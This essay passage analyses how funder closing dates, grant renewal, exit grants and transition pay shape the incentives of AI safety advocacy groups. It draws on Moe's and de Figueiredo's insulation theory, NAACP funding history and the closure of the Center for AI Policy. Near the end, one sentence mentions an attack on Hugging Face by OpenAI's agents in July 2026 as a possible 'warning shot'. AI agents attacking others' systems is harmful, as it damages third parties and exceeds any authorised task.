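The effect of renewal also depends on what the funder rewards. A foundation could renew the grants of groups that publicly correct their own forecasts and drop those that never do. A group would then risk its income by exaggerating. But the foundation would have to tell real corrections from token concessions, which requires it to understand the danger about as well as its grantees do.

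### Exit grants

An exit grant can also undo the effect of a closing date. If the departing funder in the example gave the group a $100 million endowment on its last day, that gift would be worth $61.4 million today, exactly the amount the closing date had removed.

The endowment's terms determine whether it restores the group's stake in restriction. If the group may use the money only to campaign for restrictions on AI, it still needs the issue to continue. If it may use the money for anything, it would lose no income when the restriction ended.

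The 61% cut therefore happens only if no replacement funder appears and the old funder neither renews its support nor leaves an endowment. A funder controls renewal and its exit grants, but it cannot prevent other donors from giving.

### Why a closing group might entrench a law

The strongest objection to closing dates is that they could make restrictions last longer. Suppose an AI safety group has helped pass a law that requires developers to get a license for their most powerful systems. If the group expects to exist for decades, it can settle for a flexible law and defend it when opponents attack. But if it will close in three years, it needs a law that will survive without its help, so it might press for precise limits written into the statute, or for regulators whom the next president cannot dismiss. Both are forms of entrenchment, which means designing a law or agency so that later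 majorities find it hard to change.

The political scientist Terry Moe made an argument of this kind about American government in his 1989 essay "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure." According to Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes on the essay, he started with interest groups because he thought politicians mostly respond to their demands. A group that wins a new agency does not own it, and the group's opponents may win the next election and take control of everything it built.

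The winners therefore try to keep the agency out of their opponents' control, which political scientists call insulation. They can write detailed laws that leave officials little discretion, staff the agency with professionals who will resist political interference, limit the number of political appointees, and move decisions toward the courts. Moe thought each of these measures would make the agency work less well, and wrote that the winners choose designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone."

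Opponents who want the agency to fail also help design it. They ask for procedures that let them delay its decisions and structures that let friendly politicians interfere. Moe used the Environmental Protection Agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration as examples, and concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

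Using precise rules to insulate policy would probably have especially serious drawbacks for AI. A statute might require a license for any system trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As developers learned to build more capable systems with less computing power, dangerous systems could fall below the limit while harmless ones stayed above it. A regulator with broad discretion could adjust the limit every year, but a hostile administration could use the same discretion to abolish it.

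### De Figueiredo's model

Moe treated political uncertainty as affecting every group. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), Rui de Figueiredo asked what happens when some groups are more likely than others to return to power. He concluded that in a system with many veto points (places where opponents can block a new law), only politically weak groups will insulate their policies.

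An earlier version, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), contains the full model. Two groups compete for power over an endless series of periods. In each period, one group takes power at random, carries out its own program and decides whether to cancel its rival's. A group gets a payoff of 1 when only its program is running, b when both are running, and 0 when only its rival's is. It values each period at a fraction d of the one before.

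The first time a group holds power, it can also choose to insulate its program. Its rival can then never cancel the program, but the program keeps only a fraction k of its value. Suppose that the group has a chance g of holding power in any later period, and that its rival always cancels whatever it can and does not insulate. Without insulation, the group expects

1 + d × g / (1 − d)

because its program runs now and whenever it returns to power. With insulation, it expects

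k × [1 + d × (g + b × (1 − g)) / (1 − d)]

because its weakened program also runs alongside its rival's whenever the rival is in power. Setting these equal gives the lowest k that the group would accept. The table shows the result as the largest share of the program's value that the group would give up, with d set at 0.95 and b at 0.5.

| Group's chance of holding power in a later period | Largest loss of value it would accept to insulate |
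|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 0% | 90% |

A group that expects to be in power most of the time has little reason to insulate its program, because it can restore the program after a defeat. If a group will probably never return to power, it should prefer an agency that works badly to one that its opponents can abolish. The group in the last row resembles one that is about to close, provided the closing group still cares about what happens afterwards.

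Comparing the rows shows that a closing date would affect dominant groups most, raising the share of their program's value they would give up from 5% to 90%. A weak group with a 10% chance of future influence would already give up 75% without a closing date, and closing raises that only to 90%. The objection therefore matters more for an influential policy institute with close ties to lawmakers than for a small protest group that expects to lose most of its fights.

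The model also gives a reason why groups that are about to close might compromise less. When no group can insulate its program, each may leave its rival's program alone for fear of retaliation. In de Figueiredo's equations, a group will cooperate only if b is greater than 1 − d + d × g, where b is the value of sharing as a fraction of what the group would get from having its own program alone, d is the weight it gives the next period relative to the present one, and g is the share of the time it holds power. With d at 0.95, two evenly matched groups can cooperate if sharing gives each slightly more than half of what it would get from having its own program alone. If one group holds power 90% of the time, sharing has to give that group more than 90%. An organization that is about to close cannot reward its opponents for restraint or punish them for breaking a deal, so both sides have less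 reason to make one.

### Evidence for the model

The 2001 version includes two cases that fit the theory. When Congress created a federal radio regulator in 1927, broadcasters wanted the regulation and expected little opposition, and the law gave the regulator wide discretion to act in the public interest. The second case is tariffs, which rose and fell as the parties alternated in power. Between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both houses of Congress 18 times and Democrats only five. The Republicans, as the stronger party, had not bothered to insulate their tariff policy. When the Democrats returned to power, they insulated theirs with a 1934 law that moved authority over tariffs to the president. A president of either party was likely to favor freer trade than Congress did.

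De Figueiredo chose these cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how often the theory fails. He tested the theory more systematically in *Endogenous Budget Institutions And Political Insulation* (2001), which uses records from 1865 to 1994 to study the item veto. This power lets a state governor strike individual items from a budget, and 43 of the 50 states have adopted it. A conservative majority that proposes an item veto gives up some control over spending but also makes it harder for a later liberal majority to spend freely.

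Under the theory, conservatives should propose an item veto when they hold a large majority but have usually been out of power. The measure of their past strength was who had controlled the previous three legislatures. The estimated chance of adoption was 6% per session when conservatives had been weak, 3% when their record was average and 2% when they had been strong.

This supports the theory, but not very firmly. The main result was marginally significant, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.05. Weak liberal majorities were no more likely than average ones to adopt the veto, which contradicts a version of the theory in which the veto simply moves power from the legislature to the governor. But liberals may have had no use for the veto if its main effect was to reduce spending. Researchers also disagree about how to measure electoral uncertainty and insulation, as *Strategic Delegation?* points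 out, so another study could reasonably define both differently.

A closing group would also need to know whether insulating an agency from political control helps it last. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, examined 416 US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 250 of which had been terminated by 1997. Agencies that Congress had protected from presidential control lasted longer. By his estimates, a rule limiting how many of an agency's leaders could come from one party roughly tripled the agency's expected life. Fixed terms for leaders lengthened it by about half, although the evidence for this was weaker.

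Lewis controlled for the type of work each agency did and for political conditions when Congress created it, but he had no direct measure of how strong its supporters were. Agencies with stronger supporters might have been more likely both to get protection and to survive. He argues that protected agencies last longer because protection from the president keeps their policies close to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them. If he is right, a protected AI regulator could outlast several hostile presidents but would still be vulnerable to a Congress that had turned against it.

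### Where the comparison with advocates holds and fails

An AI safety group that is about to close resembles a party that expects to lose power, because each has a brief chance to shape a law and little chance to repair it later. But in de Figueiredo's model, a group benefits whenever its program is running, even when its rival is in power. A safety group that cared only about its own income would get nothing from the law after closing, so it would have no reason to sacrifice anything to protect the law.

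A group that cared only about income might prefer a law that opponents could easily repeal, since the threat of repeal helps it raise money. The motive to make a restriction hard to repeal therefore comes mainly from sincere belief, along with some staff members' hope of working at the new regulator. A closing date weakens the financial motive to keep a fight going, but it gives sincere believers a reason to settle it permanently.

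Advocates also do not hold public office, so they cannot write the law they want as a majority party can. A nonprofit has to persuade legislators who have their own plans and also hear from AI companies. Moe's account of compromise suggests that those companies would get some of what they wanted. A group that is closing might ask for rigid rules and get a weak agency that was easy for everyone to obstruct.

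A group that plans to close has less need to entrench its law if allies such as Encode and several policy institutes will still exist in ten years to defend it. The motive to entrench would be much stronger if the whole movement depended on one funder and most of its organizations expected to close together.

A closing group would gain less from entrenching a policy in Britain than in the United States. According to De Figueiredo's working paper, Moe and his coauthor Michael Caldwell thought insulation much less useful in parliamentary systems, where a new majority can usually repeal whatever the last one passed. An international treaty might be harder to undo than either country's laws, since leaving it could damage relations with the other members.

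No study appears to have tested whether advocacy groups ask for more rigid laws as their own closing dates approach. Researchers could count rigid features, such as fixed terms and numerical limits, in the bills that groups supported before and after learning that a funder was leaving. They would also need to compare these groups with similar ones whose funding was secure, since a change in the political climate could make every group want stronger protection.

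### Comparing the remedies

A funder worried about a grantee's stake in restriction has several alternatives to shutting down. Some reduce that stake, and others make it harder for the grantee to act on it.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's closing date | That funder's grants after the date | Other donors, official roles, standing, belief | The group sounds the alarm to attract a new funder, or entrenches the law |
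| Non-renewable grants | The reward for alarming the same funder again | The reward for alarming other funders | The funder changes its mind and renews |
| Closure on a stated condition | The group's income and official role once the condition is met | Standing, belief | The group disputes whether the condition has been met |
| Published criteria for lifting a restriction | The freedom to change the test later | All four kinds of stake | The criteria turn out to be wrong |
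| Transition pay for staff | Most of the staff's loss of income | Official roles, standing, belief | Staff may welcome closure too early |
| Funding for critics | The group's control over expert information | All four kinds of stake | Critics acquire a stake in the argument |

Non-renewable grants directly address the $33 million reward in the renewal example, but they work only if grantees believe the funder will not renew. A grantee that sees a good chance of renewal still has a reason to make the danger look serious in the grant's last year.

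If a group must close when a stated condition is met, the effect on its staff's incentives depends on the condition. If the group must close when the government lifts a restriction, its staff lose their jobs on the day of repeal, which gives them the stake in the restriction that the rule was supposed to prevent. If the group must close when the restriction becomes law, as Freedom to Marry closed after its victory, its staff cannot earn a living from the restriction afterwards. But they will know that they have only one chance to write the law, and may try to make it hard to repeal. A third option is to close the group when an outside panel finds that the danger has fallen below an agreed level. The staff would then have a reason to dispute the panel's work, so the funder should not let them choose its members.

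Published criteria don't change anyone's stake in a restriction, but they limit how far people can act on it. If a group says in 2027 what evidence would persuade it to support lifting a restriction, critics can hold it to that statement in 2037. The group may still raise honest objections, since a test written in 2027 could miss a danger nobody had thought of, but it would have to explain in public why the test was no longer good enough.

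Legislators could go further and give the restriction an end date, so that its supporters had to make their case again to keep it. Lewis's results suggest that end dates make a difference, since agencies that Congress designed as temporary lasted only about a fifth as long as otherwise similar ones. But he counted agencies created for a war or an economic crisis as temporary, and their work would have ended anyway, which explains part of the difference. An end date also doesn't reduce alarm in the meantime, because supporters have to show that the danger persists each time the law comes up for renewal, much as a grantee does with a renewable grant.

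Transition pay is probably the cheapest way to reduce decision-makers' financial stake. In the worked example, six months' pay for the whole staff would cost $1.75 million, about a third of one year's income. The funder could set the money aside at the start and pay it whenever the group closed for any honest reason. Paying only if the group declared the danger over would give staff a financial reason to declare it over. Six months' pay would not compensate a founder for losing her position or persuade anyone who sincerely thought the danger was growing.

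A funder could also accept that its grantees are biased and pay other people to check their claims. Those critics should keep their funding whether or not they find errors, since critics who are paid only for finding errors will report too many. The funder could choose researchers who have no money in AI and no role in the campaign. They would still have an interest in the argument continuing, because they would no longer be needed once the campaign ended.

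Of these remedies, transition pay and outside critics seem the most useful for a funder that is not planning to close. Neither requires the funder to stop other donors from giving, and neither gives a group a new reason to entrench a law. A funder that has decided to close could also use both before it does.

### Has anyone proposed this for AI safety groups?

Nobody appears to have proposed closing dates, non-renewable grants or transition pay as a way to stop AI safety groups from acquiring a stake in restrictions. Published criteria have a partial precedent in the Future of Life Institute's two conditions for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence. Funding for critics has a partial precedent in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, which offered prizes for arguments that might change the funder's views on AI risk. The contest tested those views but did not give anyone a continuing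 job of checking the funder's grantees.

The closest proposal for closing an organization on a stated condition concerns AI companies. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly addresses readers who think a safety-minded AI company should close in some circumstances, but not yet. It asks them, "Under what conditions should they shut down?" and how anyone would know when those conditions had been met. A company that closed would give up revenue and perhaps its influence over how others build AI. An advocacy group has much less money at risk, so it should find the question easier to answer. A funder could ask for the group's closing conditions in the first grant application, before the group has hired anyone who would lose a job if it closed.

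## Would time-limited funding push AI safety groups toward short-term campaigns?

A foundation's closing date probably won't push AI safety groups toward short-term campaigns unless the date is near. Short grants are more likely to do that, and foundations that expect to last forever make many of them, too. A foundation that will close in 20 years can promise a group ten years of support, while a perpetual one may offer only one year.

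### The funder's life and the length of its grants

Suppose a group thinks it would take six years to get a good AI law passed. If it depends on one funder's one-year grants, it needs five renewals to finish. The table shows its chance of lasting that long if the funder has a 90% or 70% chance of approving each renewal.

| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | Chance of finishing at 90% | Chance of finishing at 70% |
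|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 2 years | 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 3 years | 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 6 years | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The 70% column may be more realistic if the funder wants to see results before each renewal, since a group halfway through a six-year campaign may have little to show. With one-year grants and a 70% renewal rate, the law would have to be worth about six times as much as a project the group could finish in its first year. This gives the group a strong reason to choose the quick project, even if the funder will exist for centuries.

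A funder's closing date matters once the funder has fewer years left than the campaign needs. Even then, it can pay the whole sum in advance, though it can't stop funding the work if it goes badly. Limited-life foundations in Ostrower's study made long-term grants as often as perpetual ones did, and groups that Olin and Beldon supported kept working for years after those funders closed.

Long, flexible grants are uncommon. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveys foundations and their grantees, reported in 2020 that only about one in eight grants in its data combined general operating support with a term of at least two years. Few foundations plan to close, so closing dates cannot explain most of this scarcity.

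The same center later spent three years studying MacKenzie Scott's donations and published its last report in 2025. Scott's typical gift was around $5 million. Recipients could spend it on anything, as slowly as they liked, but had no promise of another gift. Of the roughly 800 recipients that answered the final survey, nearly nine in ten said the money had strengthened their long-term finances. A single gift can therefore support long-term work if it is large and has few conditions. But Scott chose groups she thought were well run, so a less careful donor might get worse results, and the survey relied on the groups' own accounts.

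### Patrons and the civil rights movement

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether outside money starts social movements, tames them or follows them. In 1986 Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied this question in the American civil rights movement by combining newspaper reports of protests with funding data. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, they found that Black protest grew first and outside money followed. Patrons favored moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, when disruption had declined.

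Jenkins and Eckert concluded that this money had "channeled" organizations in more moderate directions, but they didn't find that it had bought off the whole movement. Some patrons knowingly gave to militant groups, apparently to help them, and the money did not seem to distract activists from the more radical Black Power agenda.

A related study in the same slides suggests that radicals can help moderates raise money. Herbert Haines followed the funding of Black organizations between 1950 and 1970 and found that moderates received more as militancy grew. If AI donors behave the same way, a protest group that demands a halt to AI development could raise the income of a policy institute that wants only modest rules, and might receive none of the money itself.

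None of this required the funder to have a closing date. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation, which is perpetual, preferred established organizations that worked in education and law in the late 1960s. Its largest grants went to the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP).

This timing could also be a problem for AI safety groups. If donors start giving after the public becomes alarmed and stop when the alarm fades, their grantees will be well funded for only a few years, no matter how long the donors plan to exist.

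### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The NAACP also received money from a fund that was spending down its assets. In 1919 Charles Garland refused a million-dollar inheritance because he objected to the economic system that had produced it. The civil libertarian Roger Baldwin persuaded him to accept the money and give it away through a new foundation, the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Garland told its directors to distribute the money "as fast as it can be put into reliable hands" and not to control what grantees did with it. The fund gave away nearly $2 million and closed within two decades (Pozen, 2025, *Could a Garland Fund 2.0 Upend America Today?*).

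In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the fund nevertheless took control of the NAACP's agenda. She calls this "movement capture," in which private funders use their money to shape the decisions of organizations that need it. She compared both organizations' archives and classified the subjects the NAACP's board discussed from 1911 to 1940. Lynching and mob violence received the most attention every year until 1931, and then attention to education rose sharply.

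The Garland Fund's first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, supported its campaign for a federal law against lynching. By 1929 the fund's assets were dwindling, and its treasurer, Morris Ernst, complained that hardly any project excited the board. The directors stopped accepting applications and began choosing projects themselves. In 1930 they voted 6–5 to pledge $100,000 for lawsuits against segregation in schools, railroad cars and housing, and against racial discrimination in juries, but the pledge did not cover work against lynching.

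The NAACP could hardly refuse the pledge, which was worth more than 90 times the $1,068 its legal defense fund had grown to in 1924. The NAACP's Walter White sent Ernst a draft of the program, writing that he had followed Ernst's suggestions and had "no pride of authorship." After the stock market crash, the funder cut the first payment to $10,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, the lawyer who ran the campaign, decided that this was too little for more than one issue and concentrated on education.

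The board minutes Francis cites are weaker evidence of capture than White's letters. Any board that had just received a grant for school lawsuits would spend more time discussing schools, whether or not it welcomed the change. White's reluctance suggests that he did not welcome it. But NAACP leader James Weldon Johnson sat on the Garland Fund's board and on the committee that drew up the plan. He had recommended work on school funding as early as 1924, though he ranked it last of five proposals.

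The historian John Fabian Witt once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the fund. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he now prefers to call the relationship "mutual remaking," because labor and civil rights groups learned from each other through the fund. He also reports that over time more of its grants went to projects that insiders sponsored.

Whoever had more influence, the campaign was a long one. The lawsuits led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools, 24 years after the pledge and more than a decade after the fund closed. Shrinking assets made the directors more selective and more controlling, but they still chose work they could not expect to finish. For an AI safety group, a funder that is about to close may therefore pose a greater risk by pushing its favorite project than by demanding quick results.

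### Forest certification

The sociologist Tim Bartley found that foundations can also shape advocacy by building a whole field of organizations. His 2007 study examined forest certification, in which independent inspectors confirm that timber comes from well-managed forests. In the 1990s several foundations coordinated their grants to support certifying bodies and encourage demand for certified wood. They also funded protest groups that pressed retailers such as Home Depot to buy it.

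Unlike the patrons Jenkins and Eckert described, these foundations could accept aggressive tactics from protesters as long as the pressure led companies toward certification, the foundations' preferred solution. But certification was voluntary, so campaigning for it drew effort away from changing the law and toward changing what companies bought.

Certification also outlasted the grants that helped start it, partly because companies pay for it. AI safety funders could do something similar by supporting evaluators until developers paid for testing. The evaluators could then plan for the long term without grants, but, as critics fear, they would have a lasting financial interest in keeping tests compulsory.

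### Results that take years

In a 2011 essay, the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt argued that short-term results are a poor measure of advocacy. An excellent campaign may fail because of an election or a scandal, and a weak one may succeed because its opponents make a mistake. Several groups usually claim credit for the same law. Teles and Schmitt thought funders should judge an organization over many years, on qualities such as its strategic skill, reputation and ability to adapt.

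Their argument rests on political experience and examples, so it does not prove that long-term judgment picks better grantees. It could also lead a funder to excuse every defeat as bad luck and support a useless, self-perpetuating group indefinitely. A compromise would be to fund a group for a long, fixed term and agree at the start on what it should be able to do by the end, such as get its amendments into bills or give lawmakers advice that they use.

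### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy shows how hard it is to combine a long-term aim with short-term money. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and allowed a small government office to block a system if its audit was unsatisfactory. The bill also covered legal liability for disasters and monitoring of the largest data centers. A year later the center revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, so that it relied more on private auditors and less on officials.

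Green-Lowe, the center's director, counted 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Three offices accepted the center's changes to their draft bills, but he would not name the offices because that would break Washington's conventions. None of the bills passed, which he blamed on the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024 and passed very little. The center reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025, then ran out of money and closed later that year.

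The center's leaders thought AI safety donors were biased toward research. Its director estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He also found that the teams making AI safety grants had four people with academic-style backgrounds for every political advocate, and he thought this made the teams more comfortable with research. A former employee guessed that direct advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding, but said unreported grants could put the real figure anywhere from 1% to 15%.

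Donors could have good reasons for this preference. A bad research paper usually wastes only money, while bad advocacy can make an issue partisan or help pass a harmful law. Tax law may matter too, because, as Pozen explains, it strictly limits lobbying by private foundations and public charities. The center was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. A private foundation's grant to such a group counts toward its 5% minimum only if the foundation monitors the spending and reports on it to the IRS.

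Witt doubts that tax advantages alone change a movement's strategy. He points out that if a pie crust needs flour and butter in fixed proportions, a baker who finds cheaper flour will make more pie without changing the recipe. The center's leaders believed that research and advocacy are needed together in the same way, because a policy idea achieves little until somebody takes it to Congress. If donors had agreed, cheaper research should have led them to fund more of both. The imbalance in their funding suggests that they either disagreed about how much advocacy research needs or doubted the particular advocates who applied.

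Funders gave the center a little explanation. They said other grants looked more valuable, and at least one tried to estimate how much good the center's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. The director sent the five largest institutional funders an advance copy of an essay that criticized them for judging applications without written criteria. Several people replied with corrections, but he said none changed his main point. No funder appears to have published a full answer.

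The center also hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs, and lost two founding members early. People familiar with AI safety funding told the former employee that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the center, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The center's closure is therefore weak evidence that donors will not fund advocacy, though it shows how little time a new group may get.

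Judging groups by how close their bills came to passing especially disadvantaged a group that had an ambitious bill and faced an unproductive Congress. The director later said that if he had known in 2023 what results donors expected for about $2 million, he might have turned down the job or changed the center's work to match. Instead, he built a staff of ten without knowing what donors expected, and he wrote that he still did not know.

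It isn't clear that insecure funding made the center's work more short-term. Green-Lowe's fundraising appeal listed 122 blog posts, 70 newsletters and 46 media appearances, all of which a donor can count after a year. But the center kept promoting its comprehensive bill while pursuing smaller measures such as whistleblower protection.

### Fast AI and slow legislatures

Many AI safety advocates would be in a hurry even with permanent funding. Thomas Larsen, who co-founded the center, left in spring 2024, less than a year after it started. According to its director, Larsen found political change harder than he had expected and doubted that the center was powerful enough to succeed in the short time he thought remained before companies deployed superintelligence.

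How much a funder's deadline matters depends on how soon an advocate thinks it will be too late for her law to help. Suppose she sees a 20% chance each year that AI will advance beyond that point. A law passed in two years would have a 64% chance of arriving in time, but one passed in six years would have only a 26% chance. After 20 years the chance would be about 1%, so a funder's plan to close then would hardly affect her strategy. If she put the yearly chance of AI passing that point at 3%, a law passed in six years would still have an 83% chance of arriving in time, and she could reasonably choose the longer campaign.

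Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by the end have to start again. A group with a one-year grant may therefore have to ask for more money while its bill is still in committee. Green-Lowe wrote that the annual spending and defense bills are essentially the only ones Congress must pass every year, and his center submitted fifteen proposals for them. A narrow amendment to one of these bills can become law in months, while a new licensing system will probably need its own bill.

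Small requests therefore fare better in the yearly spending bills, whether a group's money lasts one year or thirty. Amendments to these bills usually expire at the end of the budget year unless Congress renews them, which is an advantage for anyone worried about indefinite restrictions.

Larger laws may not pass until there is a crisis. Green-Lowe expected that congressional staff who already knew his center would ask for its advice after a "warning shot," meaning an AI accident serious enough to alarm lawmakers. If the chance of such an accident were 15% each year, a group with ten years of funding would have about an 80% chance of being there when one happened, compared with 15% for a group with one year of funding.

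The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was arguably the kind of event he had in mind, and by then the center no longer existed. Other groups could advise Congress, but Green-Lowe had said in 2025 that none of them had matched his center's model bill. People who expect AI to advance quickly may therefore want either to spend everything on a law this year or to keep an experienced team together for a crisis that could come at any time.

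### When a short campaign is better

A short campaign may be better when a group wants a narrow rule that will need little attention afterwards. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill, would have provided $5 million to develop ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check who their customers are. Supporters feared that terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon and then order the parts by mail. Green-Lowe said his center was the only organization the bill's sponsors listed as endorsing it.

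Suppose a donor had funded a two-year campaign to pass that bill, and the campaign had promised to close afterwards. If it had succeeded, its staff would have had no jobs to protect by exaggerating the danger ten years later. Freedom to Marry closed on similar terms after it won. A foundation spending heavily before its own closure could fund several such campaigns at once, since none would need its money later.

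But disbanding a campaign doesn't remove the stake of auditors, who would have kept earning fees under the center's model bill. By contrast, a law that paid once for research into screening methods would leave few people with much to gain from its renewal. A funder that wants nobody to have a stake in a restriction therefore has to look at who would earn money under the law as well as who campaigned for it.

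Disbanding can also remove people who know when the rule should change. Green-Lowe chose to work on Congress partly because it very rarely repeals its own laws. If he is right, a restriction could last for decades after its supporters have disbanded. The companies it restricts would ask for repeal whether or not the danger had passed, and lawmakers would have fewer independent experts to tell them whether it had.

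This is less of a problem if the law has its own end date. The center's former employee suggested that people who feared locking in a bad AI law could propose one that expired automatically or needed regular reauthorization. Advocates who planned to disband might resist, since they would not be there to argue for renewal. A funder could address this from the start by funding only a campaign for a bill with an expiry date and setting aside money for an independent review shortly before that date. The reviewers would not need a permanent organization, and the funder could pay them the same fee whether they recommended renewal or repeal.
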